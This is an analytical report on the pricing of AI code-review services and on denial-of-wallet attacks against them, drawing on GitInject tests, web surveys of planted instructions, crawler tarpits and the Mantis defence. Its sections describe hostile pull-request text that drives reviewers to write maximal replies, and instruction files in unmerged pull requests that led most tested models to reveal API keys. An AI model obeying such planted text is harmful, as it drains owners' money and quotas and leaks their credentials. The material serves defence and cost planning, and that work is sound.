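### From the pull request to the comments

*Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its review service, describes the process as of October 2026. When a developer opens a pull request, several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. They also read the project's CLAUDE.md files and REVIEW.md, a file of instructions for reviews only. A verification step then checks the suspected problems against what the code does, to remove false alarms. The service drops duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts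 them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average.

Developers often revise a pull request by pushing (uploading) new commits. Depending on the repository's settings, Anthropic's service reviews each pull request once, after every push, or only when someone with write access asks. Outside contributors usually work in a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository, and the service never reviews a pull request from a fork until someone with write access asks.

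By default, Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, reviews a pull request only when someone requests it. According to GitHub, users and repository owners can turn on automatic reviews, with a separate option to review every push. Copilot can explore the whole repository, load instruction files and skills (including versions changed in the pull request itself), and fetch information from other services through MCP. It skips dependency lists, log files and SVG images. The default effort level, Balanced, uses a higher-reasoning model than the cheaper Lite level. When Copilot reviews a pull request again, it may repeat comments that a developer has dismissed, so a team can pay twice for the same comment.

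OpenAI's Codex can also review every new pull request automatically. According to its documentation, *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex reads the changes and any review guidelines in AGENTS.md, but posts only issues in its two most serious categories. It can therefore read a lot of code and post very little, so the number of comments is a poor guide to the cost.

### What the vendors charge

The table adds Bugbot, a review service from Cursor, which makes a code editor. The prices come from the vendors' own pages.

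| Service | What the customer pays for | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot code review | Credits based on tokens, plus machine time on private repositories | $0.05–1 per review (Lite) or $0.25–5 (Balanced), without machine time | October 2026 |
| Anthropic Code Review | Tokens, separately from the subscription | $15–25 per review on average | October 2026 |
| Codex code review | Tokens, or credits based on them | $1.75 per million input tokens, $0.175 cached, $14 output | October 2026 |
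| Bugbot | Usage | $1.00–1.50 per review on average | August 2026 |

Copilot's pricing has the most parts. In spring 2026, GitHub charged companies $19 or $39 per user per month, which included some credits worth a cent each. Reviews use up these credits. Since 1 June 2026, reviews on private repositories have also used minutes on GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs on GitHub's machines. Customers can't work out the token cost in advance because GitHub chooses the review model and, according to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, doesn't disclose which one it used.

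An automatic Copilot review normally uses the credits of the person who opened the pull request. If that person has no Copilot licence and the organisation has allowed such reviews, the organisation pays. When a company reaches its budget, GitHub blocks reviews and other features that use credits, so heavy reviewing can make developers lose access to their coding assistant.

OpenAI publishes token prices for Codex but no current average cost per review. A review that processed 400,000 input tokens, 90% of them from the cache, and wrote 10,000 tokens would cost $0.27. *How Much Does Codex Cost?* (2026) reproduces a rate card from June with an older, higher average of about 34 credits for a review with GPT-5.4. OpenAI charges either $1.75 or 43.75 credits for the same million input tokens, so a credit is worth about four cents and that review cost about $1.36. Codex reviews now use GPT-5.3-Codex,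 which has lower token prices than GPT-5.4.

Codex subscribers may pay nothing extra for a review. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed 20 to 50 reviews per five hours on the $20-a-month Plus plan. A subscriber who reaches that limit has to wait or buy credits.

Cursor's Bugbot used to cost a flat $40 per seat per month. In *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026), Cursor announced that it would charge for usage instead, starting at each customer's first renewal after 8 June. Other vendors made similar changes. Codacy, which sells a competing tool, found in *AI code review · billing model comparison* (2026) that three of five vendors had changed their billing model between April and June. Charging for usage moves the cost of extra reviews from the vendor to the customer.

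### Where the tokens go

In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that a review system they had built used on 465 pull requests, which AI agents had written for 246 open-source repositories. Four agents reviewed each pull request for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth then fixed the problems they reported. The researchers ran the system once each with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

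The four reviewers used about 85% of the tokens and the fixing agent the rest. Most of the input, between 82% and 93% depending on the model, came from the cache. On 6% to 18% of the pull requests, the reviewers made no comments, so the fixing agent had nothing to do, but the reviewers still used tokens.

The size of the change was the strongest predictor of how many tokens a review used. Doubling the number of changed lines was associated with only 25% to 51% more tokens. If that relationship holds when a developer splits a change in half, reviewing the halves separately would take about 32% to 60% more tokens than reviewing the whole.

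Token use also depends on the files around the change. The researchers scored the code with CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is to maintain. For changes of equal size, reviewing and fixing took 22% to 35% fewer tokens in typical high-scoring code than in typical low-scoring code. File length probably explains much of the difference, since the median file was 128 lines in the high-scoring group and 2,146 in the low-scoring group. When the researchers adjusted for file length, the link between score and token use was no longer clear. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

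A flaw in the first version of the system could accidentally make a review much more expensive. Some repositories contained generated files with lines that were megabytes long, and a reviewer that searched or opened such a file received all of it. One reviewer received 1.8 million input tokens, at least a hundred times the normal amount for a similar change. On Opus 5.5, that much input would cost between $0.36 and $7.20, depending on how much came from the cache. The researchers limited line length and reran the affected pull requests.

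With Qwen3.6, the harness had to stop at least one reviewer before it finished on 103 of 461 pull requests, almost always because the reviewer was spiralling. Median token use on those pull requests was 2.6 times that on the others.

The team repeated 27 of the reviews twice more with each model. The results imply geometric standard deviations of about 1.26 for DeepSeek, 1.36 for Sonnet 5 and 1.75 for Qwen3.6. The first two are close to the 1.34 reported for agent tasks in general.

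These figures come from an experimental system, and commercial reviewers may divide the work differently. The sample contained only merged, AI-written pull requests from fairly popular projects.

*Tokenomics* (Salim, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured token use across a whole development process, in which ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of agents, wrote 30 programs with GPT-5. Review used 59.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 8.6% for writing the first version of the code. But ChatDev's review stage includes rewriting the code, and its agents repeatedly send the full code back and forth. The programs were also small, ranging from Fibonacci numbers to a chess game.

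Other systems use their tokens differently. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that the coding agent OpenHands used 45% of its tokens for editing and 39% for running code, while in another system, AgentOrchestra, a planning agent used 67%. The share used for review therefore depends heavily on the system's design, and 59.4% isn't a general estimate.

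### A monthly bill

The monthly bill for a repository is:

pull requests × reviews per pull request × cost per review

Suppose a team of ten developers opens 200 pull requests a month, and each pull request receives three more pushes after it opens. The team pays for 200 reviews a month if it reviews each pull request once, and for 800 if it also reviews every later push.

| Service and cost per review | 200 reviews | 800 reviews |
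|---|---|---|
| Copilot Lite, $0.05–1 | $10–200 | $40–800 |
| Copilot Balanced, $0.25–5 | $50–1,000 | $200–4,000 |
| Bugbot, $1.00–1.50 | $200–300 | $800–1,200 |
| Codex, $1.36 (June average) | $272 | $1,088 |
| Anthropic, $15–25 | $3,000–5,000 | $12,000–20,000 |

The Copilot rows leave out machine time and don't subtract the credits that come with a seat. Every row uses the cost of reviewing the original change as the estimate for reviewing a later push.

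Doubling any of the three variables doubles the bill, so the cost per review matters most because it varies most in practice. It differs by a factor of 500 between the cheapest Lite review and a $25 review from Anthropic. Once a team has chosen a service, reviewing every push has the largest effect in this example, multiplying the bill by four. Larger pull requests matter less. In the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, a tenfold increase in changed lines was associated with two to four times as many tokens.

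At the top of the range, review can cost more than writing the code. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code at $150–250 per developer per month. Its review service would cost this team $300–500 per developer per month with one review per pull request, or $1,200–2,000 with a review after every push.

Bugbot's old flat fee would have been $400 a month for these ten developers. At $1.25 per review, usage-based pricing is cheaper up to 320 reviews a month and more expensive after that. Teams whose agents push code many times a day are therefore the most likely to pay more. In *The new usage-based Bugbot pricing punishes iterative workflows and power users*, a Cursor customer warned that an automated loop could "silently drain hundreds of dollars" if every push started a review. This was a prediction, but at Bugbot's average price, 200 to 300 pushes would be enough to cost $300.

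### How many more pull requests are there?

AI tools make it easier to produce pull requests, and more pull requests raise the total cost of automated review. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of one company where adopting AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Automated review overtook human review there, yet the load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* reports that Anthropic, when it launched its review service in March 2026, said code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year. This is the vendor's own figure, and it measures code output rather than the number of pull requests.

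Amplifying's tracker *OpenAI Codex* attributed 5.1 million contributions on public GitHub to Codex by 9 June 2026. According to the tracker, such estimates can swing by 30% to 40% from one measurement to the next. It counts only work it can trace to the agent, so the true number is probably higher.

The total doesn't show how much more a typical maintainer receives, because AI-written contributions are very unevenly spread. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues drew their sample from 19,403 merged pull requests by AI agents in 1,164 repositories. One repository accounted for 39% of them, while 474 had only one each. If a project's pull requests double, its maintainer can expect the review bill to double too, as long as the average size and number of pushes per pull request stay the same.

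### What the money buys

The most favourable evidence comes from inside companies. Laiq and colleagues tested a four-agent reviewer at Ericsson. Developers rated 96% of its 206 findings as correct and 69% of the correct ones as important enough to fix, or about 136 findings. At ByteDance, the BitsAI-CR review system reached a precision of 75%. Neither result measures how many bugs the reviewer missed.

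*Claude’s New AI Code Review*, on besthub.dev, reports that the share of pull requests receiving a substantive comment rose from 16% to 54% with Anthropic's service. A reviewer can raise that share without finding serious bugs, so the increase is weak evidence that a review is worth $20.

Tenki, which sells a competing reviewer and so has an interest in the result, did measure missed bugs. On its own benchmark of 122 known bugs, Copilot found 24.6% and Tenki's tool found 68.9%. Tenki's published F1 scores, which combine the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are correct, imply that only about 30% of its tool's reports and 19% of Copilot's matched a known bug. Some of the others may have been real bugs missing from the list, but a developer still has to read each one to find out.

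In the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, the AI reviewers used more tokens on low-scoring code but wrote about the same number of comments, so each comment cost more. Fixing the reported problems left the median maintainability score unchanged, and among the pull requests whose score did change, more got worse than better. The researchers didn't check whether the comments were correct or whether the fixes worked.

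None of these results measures how much reviewer time the tools save, but the prices can be used to calculate how much they would have to save to pay for themselves. If an hour of a developer's time costs $100, a $20 review has to save 12 minutes, and four such reviews of one pull request have to save 48 minutes. A $1.25 review has to save only 45 seconds, though a developer could easily lose that much time reading one false alarm. Preventing a serious bug could justify even the most expensive review, but calculating that benefit requires knowing how many serious bugs the tool catches that a person would have missed.

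## How much can an outsider add to the bill of an automated reviewer?

Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request on a public repository. If an AI tool reviews every pull request, a stranger may be able to start work that the owner pays for, depending on how the owner has set up the review. In one set of tests, a single hostile pull request cost $1.11.

### Attacks in real repositories

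In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked AI tools running in real GitHub repositories. For each run, their software creates a temporary public repository and adds a workflow, a file that specifies which jobs GitHub Actions runs and which event, or trigger, starts them. It then opens a pull request or an issue containing the attack, waits for the job to finish, checks the result and deletes the repository. The researchers owned all the repositories and paid for all the runs.

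Real workflows are subject to platform rules that a simulation can leave out. A language model had suggested an attack on a workflow that repairs failing tests, and the attack worked in all five runs from the owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks, so they dropped the attack from their results.

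Most of the eleven attacks they report try to steal credentials or get a bad change approved. The denial-of-wallet attack fills the pull request's description with text and gets the model to write a very long reply. It succeeded in all five runs on each of four vendors' workflows:

| Vendor | Model | Trigger in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | `pull_request` |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | `pull_request` |
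| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | `pull_request_target` |
| Cline, which makes a coding agent | GPT-5 | `issue_comment` |

Five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%. Still, the result for Opus 4.7 is striking because every attempt to steal credentials or influence the verdict failed against that model. Isbarov and colleagues note that the denial-of-wallet text is a request to keep working, which looks less suspicious than a request for a password.

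### How the cost reaches $1.11

GitHub limits a description to 65,536 characters, which is about 22,100 tokens for Opus 4.7. The researchers had set the output limit to 32,000 tokens, and the model's reply reached it. At Opus 4.7's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the cost is:

(22,100 × $5 + 32,000 × $25) / 1,000,000 = $0.11 + $0.80 = $0.91

This figure counts the description only once. Anthropic's action, the ready-made component that runs Claude Code inside a workflow, resends the conversation at every step, which raises the cost by $0.20 to $1.11. The increase covers about 40,000 input tokens, or slightly less than two more readings of the description.

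The total is based on full price for all input. Caching would reduce it only modestly, because output accounts for 72% of the total. With the same token counts, Opus 5.5 would cost about $0.89 without caching.

A pull request could also cost more than $1.11. In the test, the long text was in the description, but a reviewer also reads the changed files, and the limit on descriptions doesn't apply to them. In the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, one reviewer accidentally received 1.8 million tokens, which would cost $9 at Opus 4.7's full input price.

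### A refusal that costs $0.32

When the model refused to produce the long reply, the run still cost $0.32, the price of about 64,000 input tokens, because the action had resent the conversation, including the long description, at each step. The successful run's input cost almost the same, about $0.31, so refusing saved only the $0.80 that run spent on output.

This makes it unclear what counts as a successful attack. Isbarov and colleagues report five successes out of five on Anthropic's workflow, but also a refusal with Anthropic's action. Either the refusal happened in a separate run or they counted it as a success. Their explanation of the defence tests suggests they counted it as a success, since they say the attack still works when tools are removed because the owner still pays for the model call.

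That definition is reasonable for a pull request sent only to waste money, because the owner gets nothing useful whether the review costs $0.32 or $1.11. But under it, a worthless one-line pull request would also count as a successful attack. Measuring how much the hostile text adds would require the cost of reviewing such a short pull request with the same workflow, which the calculation doesn't include. At $1.11, the attacked review costs about as much as an ordinary Bugbot review. An attacker does more damage by triggering many unnecessary reviews than by making one more expensive.

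### Which pull requests can reach a paid key

A workflow needs an API key or a subscription token to call a model, and the owner stores this credential on GitHub as a secret. The workflow's trigger determines whether a pull request from a fork can start a job with access to that secret.

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes the two triggers for pull requests. Under `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the pull request itself. A stranger could have rewritten that file, so GitHub withholds secrets from forks. Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the file from the project's default branch, which the stranger can't change, and supplies the secrets.

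| Trigger | What starts the workflow | Can a job started from a fork use the secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | Someone opens or updates a pull request | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Someone opens or updates a pull request | Yes |
| `issue_comment` | Someone comments on an issue or pull request | Yes |
| `workflow_run` | Another workflow runs | Yes |

These rules limit what the tests show about what strangers can do. The Anthropic and OpenAI workflows ran under `pull_request`, so they would not have had access to the key if a stranger had opened a pull request from a fork of a public repository. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* confirms that its example review workflow runs only on pull requests from branches in the same repository. Google's published workflow also uses `pull_request`, but Isbarov and colleagues switched it to `pull_request_target` because the key would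 otherwise have been unavailable to forks. Google documents that option with a security warning.

Cline's was the only one of the four workflows that strangers could start under its published settings, by writing "@cline" in a comment. An owner would have had to change the settings of the other three before a stranger could start a review, so their results show how an attack behaves once a review is running.

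As a second barrier, Anthropic's action and OpenAI's *codex action* both check that the person who triggered the run has write access to the repository. Owners can exempt named users, and Anthropic's action also lets them admit everyone. The example workflow for sorting issues that Isbarov and colleagues used was set up to admit everyone. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, part of a workflow-checking tool, rates this setting as high severity, partly because attackers could exhaust quotas and cause unexpected costs.

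A stranger's pull request can therefore cost money through Anthropic's action only if the owner has chosen a trigger that supplies the key and has relaxed the write-access check. Some owners have a reason to do both, since they depend on outside contributors and may want their work reviewed automatically.

GitHub has been making the first of these choices harder. It announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that public repositories would block that trigger from 2 December unless a policy allowed it. Private repositories are exempt, and the block doesn't apply to `issue_comment`, the trigger in Cline's workflow. The Python Software Foundation had already removed dangerous triggers from its GitHub organisations, as Fiedler and Larson (2026) describe in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*. The incidents they cite involved malicious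 software releases, not inflated bills.

### When a maintainer has to approve the run

GitHub can also hold a workflow until a maintainer approves it. GitHub (2021) introduced this requirement for first-time contributors after bad actors used pull requests to run abusive jobs. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, owners can configure the requirement, and GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days.

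If the maintainer doesn't approve the run, the agent never starts and the owner pays nothing for the model. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that once the maintainer approves it, the approval rule no longer limits what the agent does or reads. Approval also takes time. If a maintainer's time costs $100 an hour, a one-minute check costs $1.67, which is more than the attack would have cost the owner, though the check also helps protect credentials.

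On public repositories, the default approval rule for first-time contributors does little to protect a model key. RunsOn, which sells machines for GitHub Actions jobs, reports that `pull_request` waits for approval while `pull_request_target` always runs. Only `pull_request_target` gives forks access to the key, so an outsider can trigger runs that use it without approval. Someone who has had a small fix accepted may also no longer count as a first-time contributor.

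GitHub has a newer, less predictable safeguard. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that GitHub now automatically stops some runs until the owner approves them. Neither an attacker nor an owner relying on this to control costs can be sure which runs GitHub will consider suspicious.

### Instruction files that nobody has merged

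A workflow often copies the pull request's version of the project onto the machine that runs the review. If the pull request adds a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the agent may load that file as guidance from the project's owner, even though nobody has accepted the change.

Isbarov and colleagues tested an instruction for Gemini to reveal its API key in two places. The attack failed in all five runs on each of three models when they put the instruction in the pull request's description, but succeeded in every run when they put it in GEMINI.md. Seven of the nine models they tested followed malicious instruction files, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted.

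None of these files was designed to raise the bill. A file with instructions to run extra checks might raise it and would look more natural than a 65,536-character description, but the added cost is unknown.

GitHub and Anthropic have since made these files harder to load. GitHub's standard checkout component copies a project's files for a job. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version that won't fetch a fork's code under `pull_request_target`, and it planned to extend the change to older supported versions in July. Owners can opt out, and the change doesn't cover `issue_comment` or workflows that fetch the code with other commands. Before working on a pull request, Anthropic's action now restores the project's configuration from the base branch, which the pull request would be merged into.

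Neither change stops the denial-of-wallet attack, because the description can reach the model without the workflow copying any files from the fork.

### What the defences stopped

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five legitimate review tasks to see what each defence would break, and repeated every task and attack five times.

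| Defence | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that still worked | Did denial of wallet still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Yes |
| Don't leave GitHub's access token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Yes |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Yes |
| Remove Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Yes |
| Don't let the agent merge changes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Yes |
| The first three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | Yes |
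| Author filter | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | No |
| The first three defences and the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | No |

The defences that failed against denial of wallet all restrict what the agent can do or which files it can read. An agent without tools can still read a long description and write a long reply. Removing Markdown files takes away instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, but the hostile text wasn't in a file.

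The author filter blocked all nine attacks because it refused to review pull requests from anyone outside a trusted list, and all nine came from outsiders. It would not stop someone who had taken over a trusted account, and it has no effect on a malicious instruction file that the project has already merged. It also removes most of the benefit for a project that wants automated review mainly for newcomers' contributions.

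A milder version checks who requests the review instead of who wrote the code. In OpenWrt, a project that makes an operating system for routers, the *Claude Code Review* workflow starts when an owner, member or collaborator writes "/claude" in a comment on a pull request. Outsiders can still get a review if one of these people asks for it. A hostile description could make that review expensive, but the attacker can't start another by pushing a new commit.

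GitHub (2026) has added a similar control for whole workflows, with rules that set which users or roles may start them. An owner could use these rules to apply one policy instead of relying on every workflow file to contain the right check.

### A cap on the size of a pull request

Isbarov and colleagues suggest a limit on input size for owners who want to keep reviewing strangers' work automatically. The workflow would measure the pull request before calling the model and, if the pull request was too large, skip the review. Owners have to add this check themselves because they can't lower GitHub's 65,536-character limit in a workflow file. The researchers analysed the idea but didn't include it in their defence tests.

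Their cost figures suggest that capping only the description would save less on a successful attack than halving the output limit. If all the input in the $1.11 run were copies of the description, and the workflow capped the description at 10,000 characters, the input cost would fall from $0.31 to about $0.05. If the shorter text still produced a full-length reply, the output would still cost $0.80, for a total of about $0.85. The cost of a refused run would fall proportionally more, from $0.32 to about $0.05. Halving the output limit would save $0.40 on a successful attack.

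As with limits on tool outputs, a cap counted in tokens is harder to get around than one counted in characters.

Few honest contributors need a description of more than 10,000 characters, but a cap on the whole pull request would affect more of them. Renaming something throughout a project or updating generated files can change thousands of lines. The contributor could split the change into smaller pull requests, but reviewing the parts separately would probably take more tokens than reviewing the whole. A cap low enough to limit attacks would therefore make some honest work more expensive to review.

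### From one review to a total loss

If the pull requests have no honest purpose, the whole cost of reviewing them is wasted. This cost equals the number of pull requests × reviews per pull request × cost per review, just as in an ordinary monthly bill.

Isbarov and colleagues projected that 100 pull requests would cost $32 to $111, plus 400 minutes of GitHub Actions time. They calculated the range by multiplying their two observed costs by 100, without accounting for throttling or billing controls. The next table adds two cases in which the attacker also causes repeat reviews by pushing new commits.

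| Pull requests | Reviews of each | Cost per review | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $0.32 | $32 |
| 100 | 1 | $1.11 | $111 |
| 1 | 100 | $1.11 | $111 |
| 100 | 10 | $1.11 | $1,110 |

The attacker needs a GitHub account and a text to paste, and a short script could open the pull requests or push the commits. A hundred pushes to one pull request would be less conspicuous in the project's list than a hundred pull requests, but would cost the owner as much only if each push started a full review. The example workflow in Anthropic's documentation runs again after every update, but Claude skips a pull request it has already commented on. A skipped run probably still costs something, because the model has to start to find the earlier comment.

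The time available also limits the loss. Each test run used four minutes of GitHub Actions time. At that rate, if a repository runs one review at a time, an attacker can trigger 15 reviews an hour, which cost about $17 at $1.11 each. Over eight hours while the maintainers sleep, the loss would be about $133. Running reviews in parallel would increase the loss, while a spending limit or a maintainer who blocked the account would stop the attack sooner.

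Some owners would lose access instead of money. When Anthropic's action runs on a token tied to one person's Claude subscription, a stranger's pull requests use up that person's quota. Isbarov and colleagues also describe an untested way to get a project's shared API key suspended, which would stop its automated reviews without running up a large bill.

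## Who would do this, and has anyone done it?

People plant text meant to waste AI tools' resources, mostly on their own websites and often to resist crawlers that collect pages for AI companies. Three surveys published in 2026 found such text on the web, but none identified a user who lost money or quota because of it.

### What an attacker would gain

The money a victim loses goes to the model provider, so the attacker usually earns nothing. Google, whose security staff surveyed planted instructions on the web in April 2026, expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits. A criminal who can make a coding agent follow instructions would gain more by stealing a password. One exception would be the owner of a tool service that charges for each call, who earns more whenever an agent requests another page of results. This exception is an inference from how the attacks work, and the studies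 discussed here don't report a case.

A rival would gain from the loss itself, for example if a competitor's quota ran out just before a deadline. But text in a public place uses up the quota of anyone whose AI tool reads it, so a rival would need to target one particular victim, which they could do by sending pull requests to the victim's repository. A company would hardly notice a charge of about a dollar per pull request, but a volunteer whose AI reviewer runs on a personal subscription could lose access for hours.

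The people likely to carry out these attacks don't need to profit from them. A vandal only wants to annoy people and can do that without choosing a victim. The others want to keep AI tools away or slow them down. A project that rejects AI contributions would receive fewer of them, a website owner would see fewer crawlers, and a network defender would slow down an intruder's agent.

The attack also takes little effort and is easy to deny. Writing a passage in a README takes the same effort whether one agent reads it or ten thousand do. If a contributor makes a project's tests print hundreds of unnecessary lines, or a document service returns endless partial matches, the cause could be carelessness. A hidden instruction to repeat a word forever is harder to pass off as an accident, but someone who puts it on their own website may not feel any need to deny it.

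### What the surveys found

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They added results from two search engines that index internet-connected servers, then reviewed the matches to remove harmless ones such as tutorials. This left 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (separately named sites or servers). The table shows the most relevant aims of these instructions, and one instruction can have several.

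| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common aim of these instructions is to make the AI produce garbage. This earns the attacker nothing, which is evidence against the idea that lack of profit deters people. But many of these instructions would waste few tokens, because the most common template asks for random numbers and the AI can answer with a short list.

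A more resource-intensive template, an instruction to repeat the same phrase endlessly, appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. Those figures almost match the 1,022 instructions on 1,017 hosts that the researchers found in X-LLM, an HTTP header, which is information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. The two sets are probably nearly the same, and the hosts may share a server configuration. If so, far fewer than a thousand people decided to do this.

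Planted instructions are also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one page in 124,000 in Common Crawl, though a search for known phrases misses any worded differently. Site operators had written 81% of them, while comments and other posts by visitors accounted for less than 2%. This fits owners resisting automated tools better than strangers vandalising other people's pages.

Google also searched Common Crawl. It matched phrases, classified the results with its Gemini model, and then had people review them. One of its categories, "Deterring AI agents", consists mostly of requests not to crawl a site. It also includes a hidden instruction meant to lure AI readers to a separate page that never finishes loading because it sends an endless stream of text. Google thinks the author may have hoped to waste resources or cause timeouts.

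The effect of opening that page would depend on the harness. If the harness waited for the page to finish loading, the agent would stall. If it passed on whatever had arrived, the text could fill the context window, which costs about $4 on Opus 5.5. Google doesn't report that any agent followed the instruction, and it gives no count for the category. It found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but that figure covers attempts to steal or destroy data, so it doesn't show that resource exhaustion is becoming more common.

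*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two attempts to exhaust resources. An article on a personal website contained a hidden instruction to print one word five million times. This would cost at least $100 on Opus 5.5, but a cap of 128,000 output tokens would end the reply at $2.56. Unit 42 rates this kind of instruction as low severity, a category it describes as playful, protective or non-malicious. Another site contained a fork bomb, a command that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer crashes. Unit 42 rates that as critical, but it would exhaust the victim's computer, not their quota.

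### Do models obey these instructions?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's full response. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and closed-source models, such as GPT, in 0.6%.

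If a closed-source model followed a demand for endless text 0.6% of the time, and each of those replies ran to a 16,384-token cap, the average loss on Opus 5.5 would be about a fifth of a cent per visit. This estimate is rough because the 100 instructions had various aims, and models may follow some kinds more often than others.

Many of the instructions would also never reach a model, because about half of those in the full collection were in HTTP headers, which only one of the four tested formats included. The results apply to crude instructions, most of which tell the model to ignore earlier ones. A decoy problem like OverThink's gives the model a reason to do the extra work and was much more reliable in tests.

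Authors tend to leave these instructions in place. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had such an instruction in that copy.

### Tarpits for crawlers

Some website owners use a tarpit, a program that feeds a crawler endless generated pages. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but some crawlers ignore it.

A developer using the name Aaron B released Nepenthes, one of the best-known tarpits, in January 2025. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, it generates deliberately slow-loading pages of random links that lead only to more such pages. A crawler that follows every link never reaches the end. A site owner can use the maze to hide real pages among fake ones, or just to waste the crawler's time and computing power.

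Aaron B wasn't trying to make money. They told 404 Media that "we have to start causing real pain to those above". In an interview for Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, they urged people to fight back "even if it's not successful". Someone with that attitude may keep a trap running without any evidence that it works. Aaron B reported millions of visits from bots, while a forum user who claimed to run an AI company said such traps were easy to avoid.

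A similar program, iocaine, generates garbage but doesn't try to slow crawlers down. The site's owner sets up the web server to send crawlers to the garbage and everyone else to the real site.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, offers a milder version to all its customers. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), the service adds hidden links to a site when it detects unauthorised crawling. The links lead to pages that an AI model wrote in advance. These pages have nothing to do with the site, but they contain real scientific information because Cloudflare didn't want to spread falsehoods. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking, which can alert a crawler's operator, who may then change tactics. The links also help to identify bots, since a person is unlikely to go four links deep into irrelevant text. The announcement gives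 no figures for how much crawling the service wastes.

In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) measured how much crawlers would download. He built a website for a fictitious company, with tens of billions of possible pages, and didn't block or slow any visitor. The site served a billion requests in five months. Alibaba's Qwen crawler made 248 million of them, OpenAI's GPTBot 151 million and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million. At one point the Qwen crawler overwhelmed the site's server. Running a trap this large also takes computing and network capacity, and Silvers relied on donations of both. He didn't estimate what the crawlers' operators spent.

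Those operators don't necessarily pay for tokens, because a crawler can download and store a page without running a model. AI tools that read pages for a user do run a model, but they seem to have made up very little of the traffic. Silvers lists OpenAI's ChatGPT separately, with only 9,274 requests. If each request was a chatbot reading a full page for a user, at Anthropic's average of 2,500 tokens per page, they would have cost about $93 in total at Opus 5.5's input price.

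Tarpit pages can end up in the data that companies use to train models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 564 documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that Reddit users had identified as tarpits or data-poisoning services, which serve deliberately wrong text or code. One Nepenthes page had also reached FineWeb, a public training dataset. In tests, 16.4% of tarpit output passed the filters that dataset builders use, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised that to 91.9%. These results concern training data and don't show whether tarpits raised anyone's costs.

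The researchers also identified 3,312 actions against AI that people had discussed or reported on Reddit. In communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted crawling or training data, mainly by altering images to make them less useful for training. These activists therefore mostly target the companies that build models. But many of the communities are about AI art, so they may not reflect what software developers would do.

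### Wasting an intruder's tokens

A tarpit can waste an opponent's tokens if the opponent is an AI agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a system for defending computers against agents that break into them automatically.

Mantis runs a fake service with an obvious weakness, such as a file server that lets anyone log in. When an agent exploits the weakness, the server's reply includes text that a human wouldn't see in an ordinary terminal. The text congratulates the agent on its progress and directs it to search a set of folders for the information it needs to finish the attack. Each folder contains more folders, which Mantis generates as the agent opens them, repeating the instruction with every listing. Mantis sends the text only after the break-in because an honest visitor is unlikely to exploit the weakness. Pasquini and colleagues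 also found that agents were easier to steer after signs that their attack was succeeding.

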